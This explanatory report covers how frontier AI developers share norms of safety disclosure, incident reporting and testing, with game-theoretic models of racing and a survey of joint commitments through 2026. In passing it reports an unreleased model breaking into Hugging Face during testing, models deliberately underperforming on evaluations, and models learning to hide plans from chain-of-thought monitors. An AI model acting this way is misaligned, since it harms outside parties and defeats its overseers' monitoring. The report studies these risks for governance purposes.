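# Shared norms of disclosure and conduct among AI developers with different safety standards

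## What are the shared norms in question, and how do developers' safety standards differ?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known in the West, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are the best known in China. They compete hard, and each decides largely for itself which dangers to test for, what to do if it finds one, and how much to tell the public. A shared norm is a rule of behaviour that several developers follow partly because they expect the others to follow it and to object to breaches. Some such norms have developed since 2023. But the developers disagree about safety, deeply on some points, so it is not obvious that they can maintain shared norms about it.

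In August 2026 OpenAI found signs that Astra, a model it was developing, had become dangerously good at breaking into computers, and said so publicly. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company paused work on Astra, held back its largest training run and required a new kind of monitoring for its most capable training runs, which uses roughly 20% more computing. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that, with the right tools and access, the model could discover unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

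Suppose a second developer has a model with the same ability, runs the same tests, tells nobody and releases on schedule. (Unlike Astra, this developer is invented.) Its customers get the model sooner, it saves the 20%, and nobody outside the company knows there is anything to object to. Whether it has broken a rule depends on the kind of rule.

The rule "publish your safety tests when you release a model" can be a norm, a voluntary commitment, a technical standard or a law. As a norm, it rests on expectation. Developers publish a system card, which is a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, and people complain when one is missing. As a voluntary commitment, it is a public promise that no law requires. Anthropic (2026) calls its own safety policy a "voluntary framework" and promises in it to publish a risk analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those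 it has already analysed. As a technical standard, it would be a detailed specification, usually from a body such as the International Organization for Standardization, that sets out which tests to run, under what conditions, and in what format to report them, so that an outsider could check the work. As law, it is a duty that a state enforces. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document from May 2026, treats the company's model reports as the "Transparency Reports" that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act calls for.

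A rule can move from one of these forms to another. Developers' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for the Californian act, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A rule can also exist in several forms at once. When OpenAI (2026) announced its compliance document, it kept its older voluntary framework for practices that go beyond what the law requires. A law about publishing would apply to the imaginary developer's silence, but it might not apply to the release.

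### Disclosure, incidents and conduct

Disclosure norms cover what a developer publishes about its models and its own rules. Besides system cards, the main document is the safety framework, which sets out which capabilities the developer treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Twelve developers had published one by late 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Reports on individual models have become long. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has chapters on safeguards, weapons and hacking, and a section on whether the model noticed the tests and deliberately did badly in them.

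A system card describes a model around the time of release, so it can't cover what goes wrong afterwards, and it may leave out what went wrong before. Norms on incident reporting are meant to fill that gap. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits set for it. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents and began to roll out a new internal process for reporting safety problems. Under its compliance framework, OpenAI investigates an incident, checks whether any law requires a report, and then considers whether other outreach is "advisable". A norm would be useful here because, when no law requires a report, the decision rests with the party that has the most reason to keep quiet.

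Norms of conduct concern what a developer does, whether or not it publishes anything. The most familiar is to test models before release. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to assessing each new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before its first external deployment, except in low-risk cases such as deployment to a small group of trusted testers. Another norm is to warn outsiders whom a model has affected. During testing in July 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A company in that position needs to know about the breach before it can repair it.

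Developers can also leave their staff free to raise concerns. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to accepting anonymous reports of breaches, giving staff a choice of who receives them, protecting staff from retaliation, and not using non-disparagement clauses to keep safety concerns from the public.

The last proposed norm of conduct is not to train away a model's readable reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and developers monitor that text (the "chain of thought") for signs of trouble. If a developer penalises a model in training for writing down a bad plan, the model may still have the plan but no longer write it down. OpenAI lists the ability to evade this monitoring as a mark of the second of its three tiers of loss-of-control risk. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026)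 includes wider use of the monitoring among OpenAI's new safeguards.

### What developers do now

Anthropic's policy dates from July 2026 and Google's from April. OpenAI works from two documents, the compliance framework and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second of which it has been rewriting since August 2026. METR's list included frameworks from Meta and xAI but none from Chinese developers, though a company can test for dangers without publishing its rules for doing so. In the comparison below, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "weights" are a model's trained parameters. The entries on dangers and triggers for Meta and xAI come from their 2025 frameworks.

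| Developer | Dangers covered | What triggers action | Outside testing | Published at release | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | A model crosses one of four capability thresholds | Outside review of risk reports, compulsory if a model can automate AI research and the public report has significant redactions | System card; separately, a risk report every 3–6 months | Closed |
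| OpenAI | Cyber attack; CBRN; loss of control; manipulation ("exploratory") | "High" capability blocks release until safeguards reduce the risk; "Critical" also requires safeguards during development | Optional under the framework; four outside groups began assessments in November 2026 | System card or similar report | Closed for its strongest models |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN; cyber attack; manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | A model reaches an "alert threshold" set below a critical capability level | Where the company thinks it appropriate; included in the Argon report | Safety and security report (Argon) | Closed for Gemini, open for Gemma |
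| Meta | Cyber attack; chemical and biological weapons | High risk stops release; critical risk stops development | Outside experts help to identify threats | Model card | Open for the Llama models |
| xAI | Weapons and cyber misuse; loss of control | Scores on named benchmarks | The EU code's safety chapter, which xAI signed in 2025, requires it with exceptions | Model card | Closed at launch; some older models open |
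| DeepSeek | No framework on METR's list | No published threshold on that list | Anyone can test the downloaded model | Technical report | Open |
| Alibaba | No framework on METR's list | No published threshold on that list | Anyone can test the open models | Technical report | Many open, some closed |

How much the other columns matter depends on whether a model's weights are open. A developer can monitor the use of a closed model, add filters and withdraw it, but it can do none of this to downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so any testing it means to act on must come before release. But outsiders can examine an open-weight model without permission, while testers of a closed model depend on the access its developer grants. OpenAI has recently granted more access, announcing in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate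 its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, under protocols that include an on-site environment and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

### Three sources of disagreement

Some of the differences are in strictness, where developers agree that something is dangerous but one does more about it. On biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic and OpenAI draw similar lines. Anthropic sets its threshold at significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making and using a weapon that could kill on a catastrophic scale. OpenAI sets its second tier at meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021.

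The standards differ more on when safeguards must begin. At the Critical level, OpenAI requires them during development. For misuse risks, Google requires deployment safeguards only before external release, though it also expects security around the weights. This difference matters because OpenAI's model got into Hugging Face during testing, before its release. OpenAI was not monitoring that model because, by Constantin's account of its chief scientist's remarks, the company had underestimated what the model could do. By November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal use that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

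Disagreements over strictness are the easiest of these to negotiate, since both sides know what "more" and "less" would mean and can meet in between. The obstacle is cost, because the laxer company would have to start paying for safety measures that the stricter one already funds.

Differences of method are harder to see. Two developers may worry about the same danger but use different methods to decide whether a model poses it. Under its 2025 framework, xAI compared a model's scores on specific benchmarks with fixed numbers. OpenAI uses test scores as a first screen, adds expert judgement, and has treated some models as over a threshold because it could not rule out that they were. Google may judge whether its models can automate AI research by looking at how much they already speed up its own research.

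Anthropic began nearer the fixed-number end and moved away from it. Its original policy called for evaluations every three months. Anthropic (2026) records on its policy page that it once finished a round three days late and then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushing the work. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model is sufficiently far from each threshold. This change was reasonable, because tests written early can miss unforeseen dangers, but it left more to judgment. In February 2026 the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but conceded that such conclusions now needed "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

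OpenAI is moving the same way. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

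Differences in how developers assess models can hide disagreement. Two companies might each declare a model "below the threshold", one based on a benchmark score and the other after a long internal argument. They could sign the same promise and never find out that they meant different things by it.

Developers also disagree about which risks are real, or at least serious enough to plan for. Manipulation is the clearest example. OpenAI's first framework had a category for persuasion, whose top level was a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief. The company dropped the category in April 2025 (Fortune, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the revised framework tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI judged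 that persuasion did not qualify. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi called the argument "entirely unpersuasive". He granted that society must deal with much of the problem but denied that this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. Google still counts harmful manipulation among its severe risks.

OpenAI brought manipulation back in its 2026 compliance framework, which it wrote to satisfy Californian and European rules. But the company seems not to have changed its mind about the subject, since it calls its approach there "exploratory", sets out no tiers, and prefers monitoring for manipulation after release to testing for it before.

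Cyber attacks divide the developers differently. Had Anthropic trained Astra, the model's hacking skill would not by itself have crossed any of the four thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic could still have responded, since it says that it handles other concerns through its usage policy and may pause development in cases the safety policy does not cover. It reserves the safety policy for the very worst outcomes, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with legal definitions elsewhere. OpenAI's compliance framework covers any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers can compromise much more easily on how many tests to run than on whether a danger belongs on the list, because the side that doubts it belongs there regards any time spent on it as wasted.

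### A common norm without a common standard

Developers can still share a norm of disclosure, which requires each only to say what it does, without adopting a common standard that requires them all to do the same thing. For example, METR found common elements across twelve companies' frameworks, including conditions for halting development and a timetable for evaluations, but still concluded that each policy "reflects a distinct approach to AI risk management".

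The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, runs a reporting scheme on this principle, in which developers describe their own practices. In an entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reports that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, probed GPT-4o before launch. Another developer could use ten testers, or none, and report that just as truthfully.

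Disclosure norms are attractive because a company can join without conceding that its rivals are right about anything, and readers can then compare companies. But a company can also comply in full by describing a weak practice accurately or a strong one vaguely. The phrase "where appropriate" appears often in these documents. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the newsletter author frontierrisk thought the 2026 revision was an improvement but complained that it still relied on the company's internal judgement, with little accountability to anyone outside.

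Developers with different safety standards can share norms on incident reporting and the treatment of staff about as easily as norms on disclosure. Two companies can disagree completely about manipulation and still both refrain from silencing employees. Testing before release is a middle case, since developers can all promise to test and then test for different things. For some safeguards, though, a shared norm of openness is not enough. Google warns that certain protections lose much of their social value unless every relevant developer adopts them. Protecting a model's weights from theft is an example. If several companies have equally dangerous models, a thief only needs to steal from the company with the weakest security, and describing that security publicly does not improve it.

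## Why would a developer keep a rule that its rivals may break?

A developer that delays a release to test a model, or pays for the extra monitoring that OpenAI introduced with Astra, lowers the risk of a disaster that would hurt the whole industry. Rivals that do neither are free riding, because they benefit from its restraint without sharing the burden, and they may also win some of its customers.

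In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), begins from that exchange and asks why coordination is so hard. If nobody can enforce an agreement, a developer needs some other reason to keep it, and the one usually proposed is that it will meet the same rivals again.

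### The repeated game

Suppose two developers share a rule, such as running a full set of safety tests before every release. In each period, each developer either keeps the rule or breaks it. A developer earns T if it breaks the rule while the other keeps it, R if both keep it, and P if both break it. T is larger than R, which is larger than P. A developer that keeps the rule while the other breaks it earns the least. If they played only once, both would break the rule, even though each would earn more if both kept it.

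Now suppose the two developers play indefinitely, and each keeps the rule until it catches the other breaking it, then breaks it in every later period. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Let q be the chance per period of detecting a breach, and let d be the weight a developer gives to the next period, so that at d = 0.9 a dollar next period counts as 90 cents today.

A developer that always complies earns R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1−d). A developer that breaches earns T straight away. With probability q its rival notices, and from the next period on it earns P for ever. Otherwise it is back where it started and can breach again. The value of breaching, V, therefore satisfies

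V = T + d × [q × P/(1−d) + (1−q) × V]

Compliance pays when R/(1−d) is at least V, which rearranges to

d ≥ (T−R) / ((T−R) + q(R−P))

T−R is the temptation, or what the developer gains today by breaking the rule. R−P is what the developer loses in every later period once cooperation has ended. The formula multiplies that loss by q because the developer suffers it only if somebody notices the breach.

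Suppose a developer's payoff in each round is 5 if it alone breaches the rule (T), 3 if it and its rival both comply (R), and 1 if both breach (P). It values each round at d times the one before, and a detected breach ends compliance on both sides for good. If every breach is detected, complying is at least as good as breaching when d is 0.50 or higher. If only one breach in five is detected, d must be at least 0.83. At d = 0.6, for instance, permanent compliance is worth 7.5, while breaching is worth 6.5 to a developer that is sure to be caught and about 10.2 to one that has a 20% chance of being caught each time.

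A developer with laxer standards thinks many of the tests are pointless, so it finds compliance more burdensome. Suppose its R is 2 instead of 3.

| Chance per period that a breach is detected | Minimum d, stricter developer (R = 3) | Minimum d, laxer developer (R = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

Laxer standards make cooperation harder by raising the temptation to breach (from 2 to 3) and lowering what the developer stands to lose afterwards (from 2 to 1). The rule survives only if both developers want to keep it, so the requirement depends on the one that cares less about it, and no amount of patience from the stricter developer can make up for this.

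Better detection makes up for it, within limits. With these payoffs, the laxer developer needs a detection rate three times as high as the stricter one does at any d. At d = 0.9 that means 33% against 11%, which seems achievable. But q can't go above 1, so a lax developer with d below 0.75 will break the rule even if it is certain to be caught.

Developers who disagree about safety should therefore start with rules whose breach is easy to see. Anyone can notice a missing system card on release day, but outsiders might never learn of a skipped internal test. Even public documents need monitoring. *Silent Revision* (2026) measures unannounced changes to developers' safety frameworks by comparing each edit with the company's own account of it, and a non-profit called The Midas Project keeps a running log of such edits. If outsiders need special tools to spot changes to a published text, they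 are presumably much less likely to spot a breach inside a training run.

The game assumes, among other things, that nobody raises a false alarm and that both sides agree on what counts as a breach. If there were a 5% chance each period that one developer wrongly accused the other, a grim trigger would more likely than not have ended the agreement by the fourteenth period. The game also has only two developers. With ten, the other nine would have to decide whether to abandon a useful rule to punish one offender.

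The most serious omission is probably that the game may end. A developer that expects one release to settle the competition has little reason to care about what happens afterwards, so its d falls towards zero, below every threshold in the table.

### Silence as bad news

Disclosure can spread without any threat of retaliation, because audiences draw conclusions from silence. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagined a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but can't lie about them. A sensible buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to reveal everything. Sanford Grossman reached the same result independently in the same year.

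Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrate the process with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, the silent students average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by revealing theirs too. The average of those still silent then falls to 2.45, more students reveal their grades, and so on to the bottom. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for AI, developers would publish their safety results without any law or pledge, since a missing result would look worse than a mediocre one.

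The argument that developers will disclose their results voluntarily requires that disclosure be free, that outsiders can verify what a developer discloses, and that they know it has something to disclose. Dye (1985) asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why managers still withhold information. One of his answers is that outsiders may not know whether a firm has anything to disclose. If some firms really have no result, a firm with a bad result can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

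Suppose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and half of all developers have tested their models. Of every 100 developers, 50 are silent because they have no results, and their models average 50. About 21 more are silent because they scored below a cut-off of about 41, and their models average about 21. Outsiders can't tell the two groups apart, so they rate every silent developer at the combined average, which is also about 41. A developer that scored 35 therefore gains by staying silent, while one that scored 45 gains by publishing. If nine in ten have tested, outsiders rate silent developers lower and the cut-off falls to about 24. Even if 99 in 100 have tested, the developers the public most needs to hear about, those scoring below about 9, still stay silent.

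Drawbacks to publishing have a similar effect. With the same spread of scores, if publishing is as bad for a developer as losing 10 points, everyone below 20 stays silent. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that details of monitoring and security could expose weaknesses to attackers, which is a legitimate reason for silence. It adds that developers may also hold back stress-test results that suggest their safeguards are inadequate. Outsiders can't tell from the silence alone which reason applies.

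A developer can also gain by not testing its model. If it suspects that the model would score 15, it may prefer to leave it untested and be rated at 41. In Dye's model, it would do better still to test in secret and publish only a good score, and a typical developer that did so could expect a rating of about 59. Not testing becomes attractive when a bad result is hard to hide, or when it obliges the developer to do something expensive.

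Compulsory disclosure can discourage firms from testing their products. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found that a seller will forgo testing only if disclosure is mandatory. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) found that firms learn more about their products' risks when they don't have to disclose what they find. In the model Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017) present in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages testing.

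Safety frameworks create the same incentive, because bad results have consequences under them, such as a delayed release. A norm of publishing results therefore also requires a norm of testing that is detailed enough to rule out weak tests.

Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than the theory predicts, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits. OpenAI's announcement about Astra may be an example, though saying that a model is alarmingly good at hacking also advertises its capabilities.

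### Races to be first

Unlike the repeated game, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that the first team to finish wins. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1−s. The teams also have a level of enmity, e. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

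Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds risk. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1.

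With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, each team chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it rises to 80%. Halving the enmity in the two-team case reduces the chance to zero. The exact numbers mean little, but they show that the outcome depends strongly on how much the competitors mind losing to each other.

The model's best-known result is that information increases the risk, from 50% to 67% if the two hostile teams learn their own capabilities or everyone's. This is a weaker argument against disclosure norms than it seems, because the teams choose once and cannot respond to what they see, so knowing that a rival is close only gives them a reason to hurry. The result is a reason for caution about publishing how close the race is, but it has little bearing on whether developers should report incidents. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy can get in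 the way of trust.

Other assumptions in this model are easier to challenge. One is that only the winner's precautions matter, but the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing, before any developer had won the race. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) notes that late entrants often do better than pioneers, and that AI may be a race with no finish. It also argues that drug companies, which care a lot about speed, haven't raced to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive.

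*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch and respond to each other. Each chooses how fast to develop, from zero to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate g somewhere in between. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

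The outcome depends on how the danger of racing compares with two cut-offs, (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α. Below the lower cut-off, firms race. Above the upper one, racing at full speed whatever the rival does is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace with safety research is. In between, either can happen. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.9, both firms would be better off keeping pace with safety research. But if its rival never slows down, a firm earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit by slowing down briefly, against 0.3448 by racing at once. This small difference is enough to keep both firms racing if each expects the other to race.

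If a firm can hide its internal progress for a time L, it can race in secret and build a lead of L × (1−g) before its rival reacts. With g = 0.5 and a lag of six months, that lead is three months of full-speed work. In the middle range of danger, where hazard also stays below a ceiling, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators embedded in the companies could shorten it. Outside access therefore gives a developer's rivals a reason to hold back, which is a stronger argument for it than the usual one about public trust.

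However, both firms in this model agree about how dangerous racing is, while real developers don't. If one put the danger at 0.9 and the other at 0.4, the second would see no reason to pace at all, and embedding evaluators would only confirm to the first that its rival was racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a similar gap, since it treats the two sides as identical, and it lists this among its limitations.

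*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects the common description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which breaking the rule is best whatever the other side does. *Racing to Ruin* gives one reason to reject it. In the paper's model, stopping is permanent and ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does, so the obstacle to stopping is a lack of trust.

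If firms trust each other too little, they race until disaster. At intermediate trust, they may either stop at once or never stop. Faster detection can do harm at that level, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. This is also free riding, even though the firm fully intends to comply after its rival does. The problem goes away once detection is fast enough.

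The number of competitors also matters. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting the same resources among more firms leads them to put less into safety and more into speed. Past a critical market size, firms race even though they expect winning to leave them worse off. Consolidation can help in some versions of the model, but it would also benefit incumbents, so their support for it deserves some suspicion.

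### Changing the payoffs

According to Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, a developer is more likely to cooperate if it is confident that others will too, would gain a lot if everyone did, would lose little by cooperating alone, would gain little by exploiting the others, and expects a bad outcome if nobody cooperates.

Suppose two developers play a single round with the payoffs from the repeated game (T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1), and a developer that complies alone earns 0. Each should breach however much it trusts its rival. If customers or courts punish breaches, so that T falls to 2, complying is the better choice for a developer that thinks its rival more than 50% likely to comply. If insurance or a subsidy also raises the payoff from complying alone to 0.5, a likelihood just over 33% is enough. In this example, trust affects the decision only once penalties have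 lowered the payoff from breaching, which suggests that developers should work on penalties before holding meetings to build trust.

Different views of risk make each condition harder to meet. A developer that sees little danger expects to lose little by defecting. A more cautious rival can infer this, so it trusts that developer less and is more afraid of being left behind. Askell and colleagues also admit that their framework oversimplifies, because cooperation comes in degrees, companies can defect without meaning to, and there may be no clear line between keeping an agreement and breaking it.

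In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom examined pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems, some of which their users had managed for centuries, and listed the conditions that tended to be present where the rules lasted. They include monitoring, penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences, and clear limits on who may use the resource.

Monitoring often took little effort. Where farmers took turns drawing water, the next in line had good reason to watch the farmer whose turn was ending. AI developers can similarly examine each other's released models, but they can't see each other's training runs.

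Small penalties prevent a false alarm from ending cooperation permanently, as it would under a grim trigger, but they deter less. Suppose every breach is detected and punished by two periods of mutual breach, after which both developers return to the rule. The stricter developer from the table now complies if its d is at least 0.62, instead of 0.50. The laxer one doesn't comply at any d unless the punishment lasts at least four periods, and with four periods its d must be at least about 0.89. So a mild penalty may work only on the developers that least need it, and Ostrom's escalating penalties for repeat offenders are essential when standards differ.

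The comparison with AI is weakest on clear membership. A village can cut off water to a farmer who ignores the rota, but nobody can stop a developer that breaks a shared rule from benefiting when its rivals' restraint lowers the risk of disaster. Developers that want to keep free riders out would have to offer members something they can withhold from everyone else, such as early warning of security flaws.

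## What have AI developers agreed to so far?

Between July 2023 and December 2026, AI developers agreed to seven joint texts about safety. Most are lists of voluntary commitments. One is a private agreement among companies, and another, the EU's Code of Practice, is optional but helps companies comply with a binding law. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI joined all but the Chinese text, more than any other developer.

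### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight promises by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, made the same promises in September, and Apple followed in 2024. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer made them.

The White House listed the promises in its September announcement. The companies would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and report publicly on what the systems could do and where they fell short. They would share information about risks with one another and with governments and researchers, guard unreleased model weights, and help outsiders find and report flaws. The other promises concerned labels for AI-generated content, research on social harms, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

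Most of these promises specify no amount, so a company that promises to invest in security can keep its word by spending any sum. The July text's commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a developer slightly behind the leaders had committed to much less. The administration appointed nobody to check compliance and set no penalty. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a false public promise as a deceptive business practice, so it might still have acted against a company that flagrantly broke its word, but it would have had to show that the promise mattered to consumers.

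Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories were a broader group than before, with xAI, Mistral of France, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu joining the leading American companies. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set out the thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below those thresholds.

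That is the strongest promise in any voluntary text discussed here. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so a developer that considers a danger far-fetched can set the threshold too high for any model to reach. Companies may also withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. The British and South Korean governments, which hosted the summit, did not appoint an inspector or set penalties. Outsiders can check whether a company published its framework by the deadline, but publication doesn't prove that the company follows it.

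### The Chinese commitments

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments under the AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry group with close ties to a government research institute. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. No Western developer took part. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be open about what their models can and cannot do, and support safety research.

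Much of this matches the White House list. Unlike the Seoul text, the alliance's text does not require thresholds or a promise to stop, so DeepSeek and Alibaba could sign it without having to produce a safety framework. Zhipu signed both texts, so it also took on the stricter Seoul commitments. The alliance set no penalty for breaking its commitments, but the signatories are subject to government regulation. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required many companies that offer generative AI to the public to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules mostly concern the content that reaches the public and deal much less with catastrophic misuse.

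### How the Frontier Model Forum agreement works

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, days after the first White House commitments, which included a promise to set up or join such a body. The Forum is a non-profit funded by its members. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six members had signed an information-sharing agreement. This agreement is the only one of the seven texts that is mainly about what developers tell each other.

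Members can share information about vulnerabilities, such as a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards; threats, such as an attempt to steal or manipulate a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Competition law is one reason to put this in writing. Rivals that share information about unreleased products can look like a cartel, and limiting the agreement to safety and security makes that charge harder to bring.

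If a member's staff find a trick that makes several companies' models give instructions for building a weapon, the agreement lets them tell the other five members privately, so that each can repair its own model before the trick spreads. Publishing the trick would also reveal it to attackers. The Forum did not announce any duty to use this private channel or any penalty for staying silent, so a member that discovers something embarrassing about its own model still has to decide whether to report it.

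In March 2025 the Forum published a description of the agreement but not its text, and it did not commit to reporting how many warnings members exchange. The public therefore can't tell whether members exchange warnings every day or have exchanged only a few in total. Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a log of unrepaired flaws would help attackers, but a yearly total of warnings would reveal almost nothing.

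The Forum can keep these warnings from non-members, which gives developers a reason to join and members a reason to keep the others' trust. But xAI and DeepSeek were outside the Forum when its members signed. If the same trick works on their models and nobody warns them, the public is still at risk.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, and the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most powerful models. More than two dozen companies signed the code early on, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. xAI signed only the safety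 and security chapter and criticised the copyright rules as overreach. The large Chinese developers did not sign.

The safety chapter is much more specific than any of the voluntary texts. A developer must write a safety framework and assess at least four dangers: cyber attack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must also bring in outside evaluators, with some exceptions, report serious incidents by deadlines that depend on the harm, and send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules. The fixed list of dangers settles some of the disputes that developers could not settle among themselves, such as the one over manipulation. Developers still decide how much risk is acceptable, but they must justify their decision.

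The code itself contains no fines, but from August 2026 the Commission can fine a developer under the act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. Meta refused the code but must still show that it complies with the act in some other way, as must xAI on transparency and copyright. Most of the detail that developers disclose goes to the AI Office, and the public gets summaries at best.

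### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI in general.) The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX), and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Zuckerberg had the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner and sent round a draft. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed.

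The text fills one page. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), it commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during both training and deployment. They must cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in ways nobody intended.
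2. An internal team with the power to make sure that these controls work as intended and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the teams running the controls and from the auditors, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

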